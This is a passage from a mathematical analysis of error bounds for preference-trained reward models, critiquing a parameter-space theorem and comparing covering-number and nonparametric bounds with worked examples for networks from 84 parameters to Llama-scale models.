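The bound of Chen and colleagues goes to zero only if the ball is small, the comparisons are numerous and cover every direction of parameter space, the reward is smooth, and some parameters in the ball match people's choices. A small, gently curved reward can meet all of these conditions, but the large reward models that developers now train cannot, because they have far more parameters than comparisons and many different sets of weights give the same reward.

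### How small the ball has to be

Once $n$ is large enough, the quadratic inequality confines the error norm to a lower range, which shrinks toward zero, or an upper range, which doesn't. Chen and colleagues rule out the upper range by making the ball too small to contain such an error. Take $\lambda = 0$. Two points in the ball are at most $2B$ apart and the gradient of $\eta$ is at most $2b_1$ long, so the error norm is at most $4b_1B$. The upper range starts at

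$$x_+ = \frac{a_1+\sqrt{a_1^2-4a_0a_2}}{2a_2},$$

so the theorem requires $4b_1B < x_+$. As $n$ grows, $x_+$ rises to $\gamma\alpha^{3/2}/\kappa$, and the condition becomes

$$B \;<\; \frac{\gamma\,\alpha^{3/2}}{4b_1\big(8\gamma b_1b_2 + d\,(b_1c_1+2c_2)\big)}.$$

The permitted radius shrinks quickly with the number of parameters. The eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ add up to the average squared length of $\nabla\eta_i(\theta^*)$, which is at most $4b_1^2$. There are $d$ of them, so the smallest, $\alpha$, is at most $4b_1^2/d$. Substituting this gives

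$$B \;<\; \frac{2\gamma\,b_1^2}{d^{5/2}\,(b_1c_1+2c_2)}.$$

With $\gamma = 1/4$ (its largest possible value), $b_1 = c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 0$, the radius must be below 0.0016 for 10 parameters and below 0.000008 for 84. For 8 billion parameters, the limit is about $10^{-25}$, far below the rounding error of a stored weight.

Holding $b_1$ fixed slightly overstates the decline, because adding parameters usually lengthens the gradient. If $b_1$ grows like $\sqrt d$, the limit falls like $1/d^2$. Part of the decline also comes from the proof, which loses a factor of $d$ when it passes from the entries of the residual-weighted Hessian to the whole matrix. With a direct bound on the matrix and $b_1$ fixed, the limit would fall like $1/d^{3/2}$. Raising $\lambda$ also relaxes the radius limit, up to $\gamma\alpha/(2\kappa)$, but the theorem then needs more comparisons.

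### How many comparisons the theorem needs

The two ranges separate only when $a_0$ falls below $a_1^2/(4a_2)$. Chen and colleagues prove that this happens beyond some $n^*$ without working out its size. At $\lambda = 0$, $a_1$ is at most $\gamma$ and $a_0$ is at least $\sqrt{d/n}$, so $n$ must exceed $16d\kappa^2/(\gamma^4\alpha^3)$. The limit on $\alpha$ then gives

$$n \;>\; \frac{d^6c_1^2}{4\gamma^4b_1^4} \;\ge\; 64\,d^6\,\frac{c_1^2}{b_1^4}.$$

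For the 84-parameter reward network in the HalfCheetah experiment, this is about 20 trillion comparisons if $c_1 = b_1^2$, and about 2 billion if $c_1$ is a hundredth of that. Chen and colleagues trained the network on 100 comparisons and then added 50, so Theorem 1 doesn't apply to this experiment unless the network was extremely close to linear.

### The conditions in the one-parameter example

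In the earlier example, the reward is $\theta + \theta^2/4$, the opponent's reward is 0, $\theta^* = 0.5$ and $B = 1$. The paper doesn't treat this example; the figures below come from putting the example's constants into the theorem's formulas.

With $B = 1$, the condition requires a radius below 0.032, so it fails by a factor of about 30. Shrinking the ball doesn't help, because it is centred at zero and must contain 0.5. $B$ therefore has to be at least 0.5, and at $B = 0.5$ the limit is only 0.05.

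The condition can be met if the true parameter is moved to $\theta^* = 0$, the centre of the ball. Then $\alpha = 1$, $\gamma$ is close to ¼ and $\kappa$ is close to 1.5. The large-sample limit on the radius is about 0.04. At $\delta = 0.05$, the two ranges separate at about 130,000 comparisons.

| Comparisons | Largest radius allowed | Theorem's limit on the error | Typical error without the ball |
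|---|---|---|---|
| 130,000 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.0055 |
| 1 million | 0.036 | 0.016 | 0.0020 |
| 100 million | 0.040 | 0.0014 | 0.0002 |

At 130,000 comparisons, the theorem's bound adds nothing, because confining the estimate to a ball of radius 0.02 around $\theta^*$ already keeps the error below 0.02. The bound drops below 0.02 only after about 310,000 comparisons.

The estimate converges for any radius below 2, because this reward increases with $\theta$ from $-2$ upwards and the loss therefore has a single minimum. The bound permits a radius only about one-fiftieth as large. The more careful Taylor step, which replaces $a_2$ with $a_2/3$, would raise the permitted radius to about 0.11.

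### The loss is convex wherever the theorem applies

The small ball has a consequence that Chen and colleagues don't mention. Their lower bound on the curvature holds at every point of the ball, not only between $\theta^*$ and $\hat\theta$. Along any unit direction, the second derivative of the loss is at least

$$\gamma\alpha - h_n - \kappa\,\|\theta-\theta^*\|,$$

and the distance is at most $2B$. The radius condition makes $2B\kappa$ smaller than $\gamma\alpha - h_n$, because $\sqrt\alpha$ can't exceed $2b_1$. So whenever the condition and the probabilistic bounds hold, the loss curves upward everywhere in the ball, as it does for a linear reward with good coverage.

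This rules out most neural networks if the ball is centred at zero. Swapping two hidden units changes neither the rewards nor the length of the parameter vector, so the original and swapped vectors lie in the same ball. With unlimited data, both minimise the loss, but a strictly convex loss has only one minimiser. The two vectors coincide only if the units are identical, and then raising one unit's outgoing weights and lowering the other's by the same amount changes no reward, so $\alpha = 0$ and the theorem still fails. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) notes that attention heads can also be swapped, so transformers have the same problem.

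An easy way around this is to let $\theta$ stand for the change from some starting weights instead of the weights themselves. The ball then surrounds the starting point, and a small enough ball excludes the swapped copies. The theorem's assumptions allow this, but $\theta^*$ must then lie very close to the starting point.

### More parameters than comparisons

The theorem also requires $\alpha > 0$, which fails whenever there are fewer comparisons than parameters ($n < d$). Each comparison adds one outer product $\nabla\eta_i\nabla\eta_i^\top$ to $\Sigma$, covering a single direction, so fewer than $d$ comparisons leave some direction uncovered. Repeating a comparison adds the same direction again, so the data must include at least $d$ different pairs.

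A positive $\lambda$ can't make up for a missing direction, because at $\alpha = 0$ the constant $a_1$ is never positive.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fitted eight reward models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to an unusually large set of 26 million curated preference pairs, using the Bradley-Terry loss. (One experimental model also used 14 million pairs with reversed labels.) The 8-billion-parameter models still have about 300 parameters per curated comparison, so at least 99.7% of the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ are zero. Even the smallest model has 23 parameters per comparison.

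One of the Skywork models starts from Llama 3.1 8B, whose final hidden vector has 4,096 entries. If training adjusts only the last layer, the reward is linear in those features and has more than 6,000 comparisons per parameter. But the theorem for nonlinear rewards is meant for training that changes the features too, and the model then has far more parameters than comparisons.

### Different weights, same reward

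Collecting more comparisons than parameters may still leave $\alpha$ at zero. Consider the small network

$$r_\theta(x) = a\,\mathrm{relu}(wx), \qquad \mathrm{relu}(z) = \max(0,z),$$

with parameters $\theta = (a, w)$. For any $c > 0$, $\mathrm{relu}(cwx) = c\,\mathrm{relu}(wx)$, so the parameters $(a/c,\,cw)$ give the same reward as $(a,w)$ for every input. Differentiating in $c$ at $c=1$ gives the direction in which the parameters move without changing any reward, $v = (-a, w)$. Where $wx > 0$, the gradient of the reward is $(wx,\,ax)$, and

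$$\nabla r_\theta(x)^\top v = -awx + awx = 0.$$

Where $wx < 0$, the gradient is zero, so the product is again zero. So $\nabla\eta_i(\theta^*)^\top v = 0$ for every possible pair, with $v$ taken at $\theta^*$. Hence $\Sigma v = 0$ and $\alpha = 0$, whichever pairs people compare.

The same argument works for any bias-free ReLU network with at least one hidden layer, because multiplying the weights into a layer by $c$ and dividing the weights out of it by $c$ leaves the output unchanged. Biases don't remove the problem, because the scaling can include a hidden unit's bias along with its incoming weights. Grillo and Montúfar (2026) show in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that, for every architecture whose input and hidden layers have at least two units, the largest number of independent directions that affect the output is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden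 units. So for every dataset, $\Sigma$ has at least one zero eigenvalue per hidden unit.

No analysis can show that the estimate approaches $(2,3)$ rather than $(1,6)$, because the two settings give the same reward for every input.

Current language models use other activations, but their weights can also change without changing the output. In Llama-style models, each unit of a feed-forward block multiplies two signals, a gate and a second projection of the input. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that scaling the second projection up and the outgoing weights down by the same factor leaves the output unchanged. Attention allows many more such changes, because each head applies a value matrix to the text and then an output matrix to the result, and one can insert any invertible matrix between them together with its inverse. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in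 Gradient Flow* (2026) derives this freedom for grouped-query attention, the variant in Llama 3.1, where several heads share one value matrix.

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with 8 value heads of dimension 128. The inserted matrix has $128^2$ free entries per value head, so the weights can move in about 4.2 million directions without changing any reward. The queries and keys add fewer directions. *GaugeQuant* (2026) explains that rotary position embeddings, which encode word order by rotating queries and keys, permit only a small family of rotations there.

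Linear rewards can also have blind directions, but these are easier to remove. The sum-to-zero condition of Zhu and colleagues works everywhere because the blind direction is the same at every $\theta$. In the ReLU example, the blind direction $(-a, w)$ changes with the parameters, so a suitable constraint has to be nonlinear, such as fixing the length of each unit's incoming weights at 1.

The condition $\alpha > 0$ is equivalent to a standard one in statistics, that the Fisher information is invertible. The Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine the parameters, and for the Bradley-Terry model it is the average of $\sigma'(\eta_i)\nabla\eta_i\nabla\eta_i^\top$ at $\theta^*$. Since $\sigma'$ lies between $\gamma$ and ¼, this matrix is invertible exactly when $\Sigma$ is. *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models* (2025) contrasts the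 logistic model, whose Fisher information is invertible unless the input is constant, with neural networks, whose Fisher information is singular over a wide range of parameters. Theorem 1 thus extends the linear result to nonlinear rewards that are otherwise regular in the classical sense, which usually excludes neural networks.

### Smooth and non-smooth networks

The constant $c_2$ limits how fast the entries of the reward's Hessian change. In the ReLU example, the mixed second derivative of the reward in $a$ and $w$ is $x$ where $wx > 0$ and 0 where $wx < 0$. It jumps when $w$ crosses zero, so no finite $c_2$ exists, and the mean value theorem doesn't apply across the jump.

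A small enough ball could avoid the jumps for a fixed set of items, since a hidden unit switches on or off only when its input passes through zero. But the ball would have to shrink as the set grew. If 10,000 items give a unit inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the input closest to zero is typically about 0.0001 away.

Smooth activations avoid this problem. For a unit $a\tanh(wx)$, all derivatives exist, and if the inputs are bounded, the smallest valid $c_2$ is finite on any ball. It can still be large. The third derivative in $w$ contains $x^3$, so doubling the inputs can multiply that part of $c_2$ by eight. A tanh unit also lacks the continuous rescaling symmetry of a ReLU unit. A small tanh network with more comparisons than parameters can therefore have $\alpha > 0$, and it could meet every condition of the theorem on a ball around a suitable starting point.

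Llama-style models also use smooth activations, so smoothness is the easiest condition for them to meet if we ignore the size of the constants, but they do not meet the coverage condition.

### When no parameters match people's choices

The repair depends on residuals that average to zero at $\theta^*$. Without realizability, no such $\theta^*$ exists. The natural substitute is the parameters that minimise the expected loss, but the residuals there need not average to zero in the way the proof requires.

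Suppose people compare two pairs equally often, with reward differences $\eta_1 = \theta + \theta^2/4$ and $\eta_2 = \theta$. The first item wins 70% of the time in the first pair and 30% in the second. The best fit is $\theta = 0$, which predicts 50% for both. The mean residuals are −0.2 and 0.2, and $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ both have gradient 1 at $\theta = 0$, so the errors cancel in the gradient of the loss. They still leave a nonzero residual-weighted Hessian, because the second derivatives of $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are 0.5 and 0. Its average is $\tfrac{1}{2}(-0.2 \times 0.5) = -0.05$, and collecting more comparisons doesn't bring it closer to zero.

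The leftover does little harm in this case because the outer-product part of the curvature is 0.25, so the loss still curves upward at 0.20. The proof could handle such a case by adding the size of the leftover term to $h_n$. If the sum stays below $\gamma\alpha$ and the ball is small enough, the error bound still shrinks, but it then limits the distance to the best-fitting parameters, where the reward is still wrong. If the leftover term exceeds $\gamma\alpha$, the argument gives no bound. Chen and colleagues leave this case open.

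The radius condition makes this problem worse because it requires a small ball. Shrinking the ball to satisfy it may exclude $\theta^*$, which would violate realizability.

Even the HalfCheetah experiment probably violates realizability. Its network takes two 17-number states and a 6-number action as input, and its 84 parameters are consistent with a hidden layer of two units (80 weights, 2 biases and 2 output weights). The simulator's default reward penalizes the sum of the squares of the six action numbers. Two hidden units respond to only two directions of the action space, so they can't reproduce that penalty exactly.

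Differences between people can break the Bradley-Terry model without producing a preference cycle. Suppose half of the annotators assign A a reward 4 higher than B and value B and C equally, while the other half value A and B equally and assign B a reward 4 higher than C. Overall, 74% prefer A to B and 74% prefer B to C. A single Bradley-Terry reward that matched these two figures would predict that 89% prefer A to C, but 98% do. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, studies how such mixed preferences affect the final policy. It starts from a 2025 result by Gölz and co-workers that the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the utility RLHF achieves can grow exponentially with the Bradley-Terry temperature parameter.

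Data curation can also shift the residuals. In the large-scale stage of their pipeline, Liu and colleagues kept a pair without relabelling it if its label agreed with their current best reward model. This changes the win rates. If the first item truly wins 70% of the time and a filter keeps only the wins, the residual at $\theta^*$ is −0.3 for every remaining comparison. Curation still clearly helped. In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the initial model's benchmark scores, while adding curated pairs kept raising them. A plausible reason is that the uncurated labels had systematic errors, in which case they violated the assumption too.

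### When training stops short of the minimum

Like the older proofs, this one needs a $\hat\theta$ whose loss is no higher than the loss at $\theta^*$. This holds if $\hat\theta$ minimises the loss over the ball. Chen and colleagues instead justify it by saying that $\theta^*$ is optimal for the loss, but $\theta^*$ minimises only the expected loss, and on a finite sample other parameters usually have slightly lower loss.

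But elsewhere the paper defines $\hat\theta$ as the final parameters from training. When the loss is non-convex, these may have a higher loss than $\theta^*$, as in the one-parameter example with $k = 2$.

The loss is convex inside a ball that satisfies the radius condition, so gradient descent that stays in the ball can get arbitrarily close to the minimum. Finding the minimum becomes difficult again in any larger ball, but the theorem doesn't apply there.

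Developers of large reward models often don't want the exact minimiser. Liu and colleagues trained for a single pass over the data in their early experiments, and while building the dataset they chose among saved versions of the model by accuracy on human-verified pairs, not by training loss. With 300 parameters per comparison, the exact minimiser over a large ball would probably assign near-certainty to almost every training label, including the wrong ones. Stopping early limits this overfitting, but it also means that the deployed model is not the estimator in the theorem.

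### What the theorem does establish

Theorem 1 answers the question that Zhu and colleagues left open, and shows that a non-zero Hessian doesn't by itself force a floor in the bound. For example, the reward $\theta + \theta^2/4$ with $\theta^* = 0$ and $B = 0.036$ has $b_2 = 0.5$ and meets every condition at a million comparisons. The 2023 bound has a floor of about $0.05\,C$ there, while the new bound is 0.016 and continues to fall with more comparisons. Moving the extra term to the other side in the older proof wouldn't cover this reward, because that step requires $b_2$ below $\gamma\alpha/2 \approx 0.125$.

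However, these rewards are nearly linear within the permitted ball. At $B = 0.04$, the quadratic part of this reward is at most 0.0004, or 1% of the linear part at the edge of the ball. In general, the radius condition at $\lambda = 0$ limits the change in $\nabla\eta$ across the ball to at most $\sqrt\alpha/(2d)$.

The reward may be nearly linear in the weights during some fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues say that weight fine-tuning in language models inspired them to compress the parameter space. If the pre-trained weights are already good, training may need to change them only slightly, and over a short distance the reward is close to its first-order approximation. A ball around the pre-trained weights is then a natural choice of parameter space. They offer this as motivation and don't measure how far fine-tuning moves the weights or how curved the reward is along the way.

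Fine-tuning a small number of parameters would also address coverage, but the choice of parameters matters. Low-rank adaptation, a common method, adds the product of two thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix and trains only the thin matrices. This can bring $d$ below $n$. However, inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between the two factors leaves their product unchanged, so $\alpha$ is zero again. Freezing one factor and training the other removes that particular freedom. The reward is still nonlinear in the trained factor if later layers transform its effect, so the new theorem might cover this case, which the linear theory doesn't.

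## Bounding the error in rewards instead of parameters

A policy depends on the fitted reward only through its scores, so an error in the weights matters only if it changes those scores. Another approach therefore bounds the error in the rewards directly. This analysis doesn't differentiate the reward twice, so it has no residual-weighted Hessian to control. The bound depends instead on how many distinguishable reward functions the class contains. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) derives such a bound for preference data.

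### Covering numbers

The covering number $\mathcal N(\varepsilon)$ of a class of functions is the smallest number of functions needed to approximate every function in the class to accuracy $\varepsilon$. Each function in the class must stay within $\varepsilon$ of a single approximating function at every input.

In the one-parameter example, an item has reward $\theta+\theta^2/4$ with $|\theta|\le 1$, and its opponent has reward 0. The item's reward ranges from −0.75 to 1.25. A function that gives it −0.65 is within 0.1 of every reward between −0.75 and −0.55, so ten functions spaced 0.2 apart cover the whole range. An accuracy of 0.01 requires 100 functions. The steeper reward $\theta+2.5\theta^2$ ranges from −0.1 to 3.5, so it requires 18 functions at accuracy 0.1. Its two indistinguishable parameters, 0.5 and −0.9, give the same reward and so count as one function.

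Error bounds contain the logarithm of this number. A reward that sums two terms of the first kind, each with its own parameter, needs at most $10\times10$ functions for accuracy 0.2, so the second parameter at most doubles the logarithm. Improving the accuracy tenfold adds only about 2.3 to the logarithm for each parameter.

Zhan and colleagues use a closely related quantity, the bracketing number. A bracket is a pair of functions that bound the predicted probabilities of both outcomes from below and above, with gaps that add up to at most $\varepsilon$ over the two outcomes. If two reward functions differ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ on every item, their win probabilities differ by at most $\varepsilon/4$, because the logistic function's slope is at most ¼. A cover of the rewards at accuracy $\varepsilon/2$ therefore gives brackets of width $\varepsilon$. From here on, $\mathcal N(\varepsilon)$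 is the bracketing number.

### How a wrong reward function loses to the true one

Take a finite class of $N$ reward functions that includes the true one. For one comparison, let $p$ be the true win probability and $q$ the probability that some other function predicts. Divide the probability that the other function gave to the observed outcome by the true one, and take the square root. The expected value of the result is

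$$\sqrt{pq}+\sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)}\;\le\;1-\tfrac12(p-q)^2 .$$

With $p = 0.7$ and $q = 0.5$, the expected square root of the likelihood ratio between the wrong function and the true one is 0.979. These expectations multiply over independent comparisons, so after 1,000 of them the product is less than one in a billion. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the wrong function fits the data at least as well as the true one is at most this product.

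In general, the product over $n$ comparisons is at most $\exp(-\tfrac12\sum_i(p_i-q_i)^2)$. Allow each of the $N$ functions a failure probability of $\delta/N$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every function with $\sum_i(p_i-q_i)^2 > 2\log(N/\delta)$ has a lower likelihood than the truth. Maximum likelihood never picks such a function, so its predicted probabilities $\hat p_i$ satisfy

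$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(\hat p_i-p_i)^2\;\le\;\frac{2\log(N/\delta)}{n}.$$

For an infinite class, the same argument works with the upper functions of brackets of width $1/n$. The two probabilities in an upper function add up to at most $1+1/n$, so over $n$ comparisons the excess increases the expectation by at most a constant factor. This gives the same bound with $\log\mathcal N(1/n)$ in place of $\log N$ and slightly larger constants. Zhan and colleagues take a version of this lemma from earlier work. The bound holds on average over pairs drawn from the same distribution as the data, including pairs that nobody has compared.

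The argument assumes independent answers and realizability, but it doesn't require derivatives of the reward. If training is imperfect and the final loss exceeds the loss of the true reward by $\epsilon$, the bound on the squared error grows by a constant times $\epsilon$.

### From probabilities to reward differences

The logistic slope is at least $\gamma$ over the allowed range, so a gap of $t$ between two reward differences produces a gap of at least $\gamma t$ between the win probabilities. Let $\hat\eta$ and $\eta^*$ be the fitted and true reward differences. For a universal constant $c$,

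$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat\eta-\eta^*)^2\big]\;\le\;\frac{c\,\log(\mathcal N(1/n)/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}.$$

The factor $1/\gamma^2$ is the same as in the linear lemma, so this bound still grows exponentially with the width of the reward range.

For the one-parameter example, about $n$ brackets of width $1/n$ are enough. With $\delta = 0.05$ and the constants from the steps above, the bound behaves as follows.

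| Comparisons | Bound on the error in $\eta$ | Typical actual error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.29 | 0.021 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.0066 |
| 1 million | 0.034 | 0.0021 |

The bound is about 15 times too large, but it shrinks with more comparisons for the full ball of radius 1, where the repaired parameter bound doesn't apply. It also shrinks for $\theta+2.5\theta^2$, reaching about 0.21 at a million comparisons. For this reward, it doesn't matter which of the two equivalent parameters the estimator returns.

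Doubling every reward preserves the ranking of every pair but can make the squared error in reward differences large. Tiny errors in those differences can also reverse the order of two nearly equal answers. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that ranking error and error in reward differences are incomparable in general.

### The theorem of Zhan and colleagues

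The theorem itself bounds how much true reward a policy loses. Its data are pairs of trajectories, with the two members drawn from two fixed distributions, and it makes three assumptions:

- People prefer one trajectory to the other with probability $\Phi$ of the difference in true reward, where $\Phi$ is an increasing function such as the logistic.
- The true reward $r^*$ belongs to the class.
- Every reward in the class lies between 0 and $r_{\max}$.

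The basic version also takes the environment's response to actions as known, and a later theorem in the paper drops this.

The algorithm in the theorem chooses its policy cautiously. It keeps every reward function whose total log-likelihood is within a constant times $\log(\mathcal N(1/n)/\delta)$ of the maximum. For each policy, it computes the average reward minus the average reward of a fixed reference distribution, using the kept function that makes this difference smallest. It then chooses the policy for which this smallest difference is largest. The subtraction is necessary because comparisons determine only differences in reward. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that this optimisation is computationally hard in general, and suggest a penalised version for practice.

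Theorem 1 compares this policy with any target policy. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the target's average true reward exceeds that of the chosen policy by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{c\,C^2\kappa^2\log(\mathcal N(1/n)/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\kappa$ is one divided by the smallest slope of $\Phi$ between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$. For the logistic function this is $1/\gamma$. The coverage coefficient $C$ relates errors on the data to errors that matter for the target. For a reward function $r$ and trajectories $\tau,\tau'$, write $e_r = [r^*(\tau)-r^*(\tau')]-[r(\tau)-r(\tau')]$. Then

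$$C=\max\left\{0,\;\sup_{r}\frac{\mathbb E_{\text{target, reference}}[e_r]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\text{data}}[e_r^2]}}\right\}.$$

In the numerator, $\tau$ comes from the target policy and $\tau'$ from the reference; in the denominator, both come from the data.

In the earlier four-trajectory example, people compare the first trajectory with the second and the second with the third equally often. Zhan and colleagues allow the denominator of $C$ to average over these actual pairs. Suppose the target always produces the first trajectory and the reference always produces the third. Nobody compared these two directly, but the error in their reward difference is the sum of the errors on the two compared pairs, so $C$ is at most 2. If the target instead always produces the fourth trajectory, which appears in no comparison, some reward functions are right on all the data and wrong about the target,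 so $C$ is infinite.

Coverage has to hold for whole trajectories, not only for single steps. A simplified version of the construction in the paper's lower bound shows why. A robot takes two steps and chooses action A or B at each. Under one reward function, each A earns 1 and each B earns 0; under another, the values are reversed. The data contain only the sequences AB and BA, so both actions occur at both steps. But each sequence earns 1 in total under either function, so people are equally likely to prefer either sequence. The best policy is AA under the first function and BB under the second, and we can't determine which function is correct from any amount of such data.

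### The bound for smooth parametric classes

For rewards with parameters in a ball, the covering number follows from the gradient bound alone. If $\|\nabla r_\theta\|\le b_1$ throughout the ball, then for every item

$$|r_\theta-r_{\theta'}|\;\le\;b_1\|\theta-\theta'\|.$$

Parameters within $\varepsilon/b_1$ of each other therefore give rewards within $\varepsilon$ of each other, and covering the class reduces to covering the ball.

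To cover a ball of radius $B$ with small balls of radius $s$, keep adding centres that lie more than $s$ from all earlier ones until no more fit. Every point is then within $s$ of a centre. Balls of radius $s/2$ around the centres don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius $B+s/2$. Comparing volumes shows that there are at most $(1+2B/s)^d$ centres. With $s = \varepsilon/(2b_1)$, the accuracy that brackets of width $\varepsilon$ require, this gives

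$$\log\mathcal N(\varepsilon)\;\le\;d\,\log\Big(1+\frac{4Bb_1}{\varepsilon}\Big).$$

Setting $\varepsilon = 1/n$ gives a mean squared error in the reward differences of order

$$\frac{d\log(1+4Bb_1n)+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2n}.$$

Zhan and colleagues prove the covering bound only for linear rewards. Their proof uses linearity in just one line, to show that nearby parameters give nearby rewards. The gradient bound implies the same for nonlinear rewards.

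So the error in reward differences shrinks under weaker conditions than those of Theorem A.2, the 2023 bound with the floor. The floor comes from trying to bound the parameter error, and in some cases it is only an artifact of the proof. The new bound needs no limit on second or third derivatives, no small ball and no positive smallest eigenvalue $\alpha$. Hidden units can be rescaled or swapped, because different weights that compute the same rewards have the same error. The bound also applies to ReLU networks, since their slope can be bounded despite the kinks.

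Chen and colleagues used an 84-parameter reward network for HalfCheetah. If $Bb_1 = 10$ and realizability holds, then with the constants above, about 270,000 comparisons guarantee a root-mean-square error of at most 0.1 in the win probabilities. The parameter bound would need between 2 billion and 20 trillion comparisons in the two cases worked out earlier. The actual experiment used 150 comparisons, too few for either bound to be informative.

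The largest Skywork models have hundreds of parameters per comparison, so this bound gives no information about them either. The logarithm also makes the bound slightly weaker than the linear lemma, where the squared error falls like $d/n$. More careful arguments can often remove the logarithm by covering only the neighbourhood of the true reward at each scale.

### The dispute over complexity restrictions

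Chen and colleagues object that limiting the complexity of the reward class may exclude the true reward. Their own theorem doesn't cover that case either, because it assumes the class contains the true reward (realizability).

Their ball and gradient bound also limit the complexity of the class, and their ball is by far the tighter restriction. In the HalfCheetah calculation, enlarging the radius a thousandfold with the same $b_1$ raises the required number of comparisons from about 270,000 to about 390,000. The parameter bound, by contrast, fails once the radius exceeds its tiny limit.

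The class of reward functions must also be restricted in some way. If it contained every bounded function on an infinite set of items, a fitted reward could match all the observed comparisons and take arbitrary values everywhere else, so no theorem could guarantee its predictions for new items.

Their complaint that nobody can compute the coverage coefficient is stronger. For linear rewards, Zhan and colleagues can replace $C$ with an upper bound that depends only on the features, the data and the target policy. For general rewards, their upper bound is the square root of the largest ratio between a trajectory's probability under the target policy and its probability under the data. That ratio can grow exponentially with the length of the trajectory. If the ratio for each step is 2, the ratio for the whole trajectory can exceed a million after 20 steps.

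The difficulty affects the guarantee for the policy but not the bound on reward differences, which contains only $n$, $\delta$, $\gamma$, a universal constant and the covering number. The formula above gives an explicit limit for the covering number. However, the covering number is the same whichever pairs people compare, so it can't help a developer choose the next pair. To help with that choice, Chen and colleagues calculate the smallest eigenvalue of the data matrix at the fitted parameters.

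### Deep networks that need not contain the true reward

Realizability, the assumption that the network can represent the true reward exactly, is hard to justify for any particular network. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) drops it. The paper assumes instead that the true reward is a smooth function of its input, and lets a fully connected ReLU network grow with the data. This smoothness describes how the reward changes with the prompt, whereas $b_1$ and $b_2$ describe how it changes with the weights.

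They split the error in the learned reward into two parts. The approximation error measures how far the best network in the class is from the true reward, and it falls as the network grows. The stochastic error comes from finite data, and it rises with the covering number of the class. For a network with $D$ layers of width $W$, the covering bound they use includes a factor of $1/(W!)^D$, because reordering the units in a layer doesn't change the function. This symmetry makes the bound slightly smaller, even though it ruins the parameter bound.

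Let $p$ now be the number of input dimensions and $s$ the smoothness, roughly the number of bounded derivatives of the true reward. For a network of the right size, Luo and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\|\hat r-r^*\|^2\;\le\;K\Big((\log n)^2\,n^{-s/(p+2s)}+\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}\Big).$$

The squared norm adds up the squared errors over all possible answers and averages over prompts. $K$ depends on the comparison model, $p$, $s$, the number of answers and how well the comparisons connect them. Ignoring logarithms, the main term is proportional to $n^{-1/12}$ when $p = 10$ and $s = 1$, so halving it takes about 4,096 times as many comparisons.

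This rate is slow partly because of how it is proved. Luo and colleagues bound the largest gap between the expected and observed likelihood over the whole class, which is of order $\sqrt{\log\mathcal N/n}$. Zhan and colleagues compare each function only with the true one and get $\log\mathcal N/n$. Charles Stone showed in 1982 that, in ordinary regression, the best possible squared error for such functions falls like $n^{-2s/(p+2s)}$, or $n^{-1/6}$ here.

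The theorem specifies an architecture that is too large to be practical. Its width is a multiple of a power of $p$, and its depth grows a little more slowly than $\sqrt n$. For $p = 10$, $s = 1$ and 16,384 comparisons, the formulas give a width of 45,600 and a depth of about 43,000. The experiments with the same number of comparisons and inputs use networks with widths from 4 to 4,096 and depths from 3 to 13.

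Those experiments use two possible answers per prompt and a sinusoidal true reward. As the networks get larger, the regret (the loss of true reward from choosing the answer with the highest fitted score) first falls and then rises, and it stays near its minimum over a broad range of sizes. This agrees with the trade-off between the two errors. The experiments keep the number of comparisons fixed, so they don't test the rate.

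The bound's setting also fits text generation poorly. The bound assumes a fixed list of possible answers and requires enough comparisons to connect them all. With a thousand possible answers, its factors for coverage and the number of answers multiply to about 16,000 even in the best case, and free text has vastly more possible answers than that.

Luo and colleagues describe their work as the first non-parametric analysis of deep reward modelling. An earlier paper, *Sample Complexity of Preference-Based Nonparametric Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Networks* (2023), addresses the related problem of estimating a policy's value from preferences.

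### When people have clear preferences

An error in the reward does no harm if the best answer still has the highest score. Luo and colleagues use this to improve their regret bound when close contests are rare. Their margin condition requires that, when the best answer is compared with any other, the share of prompts on which it wins with probability at most $\tfrac12+t$ is no more than a constant times $t^{\mu/(1-\mu)}$, where $\mu$ is between 0 and 1. At $\mu = \tfrac12$ the limit is proportional to $t$, which fits two answers whose win probability is spread evenly between 50% and 100% across prompts. At $\mu = 0.8$ it is proportional to $t^4$, so close contests are much rarer.

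Let $E$ be the squared reward error. The proof divides prompts by the reward gap between the best and second-best answers. If the gap is below a threshold, a mistake adds little regret, and the margin condition makes such prompts rare. If the gap is above the threshold, a mistake requires a large reward error, which can happen on only a few prompts when $E$ is small. Choosing the threshold to balance the regret from the two groups gives a total regret of order $E^{1/(3-2\mu)}$, or $E^{1/3}$ without the margin condition.

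These exponents can be improved. The fitted score of the chosen answer is at least that of the best answer, so the regret on a prompt is at most the sum of the two answers' reward errors. This inequality gives $E^{1/2}$ without a margin condition, and the published bound improves on that only for $\mu > \tfrac12$. Combining the inequality with the margin condition gives $E^{1/(2-\mu)}$. The table shows the difference for $p = 10$ and $s = 1$, again ignoring logarithms.

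| $\mu$ | Published exponent of $E$ | Comparisons to halve the regret bound | Improved exponent | Comparisons to halve the regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 69 billion times as many | 1/2 | 17 million times as many |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 17 million times as many | 2/3 | 260,000 times as many |
| close to 1 | 1 | 4,096 times as many | 1 | 4,096 times as many |

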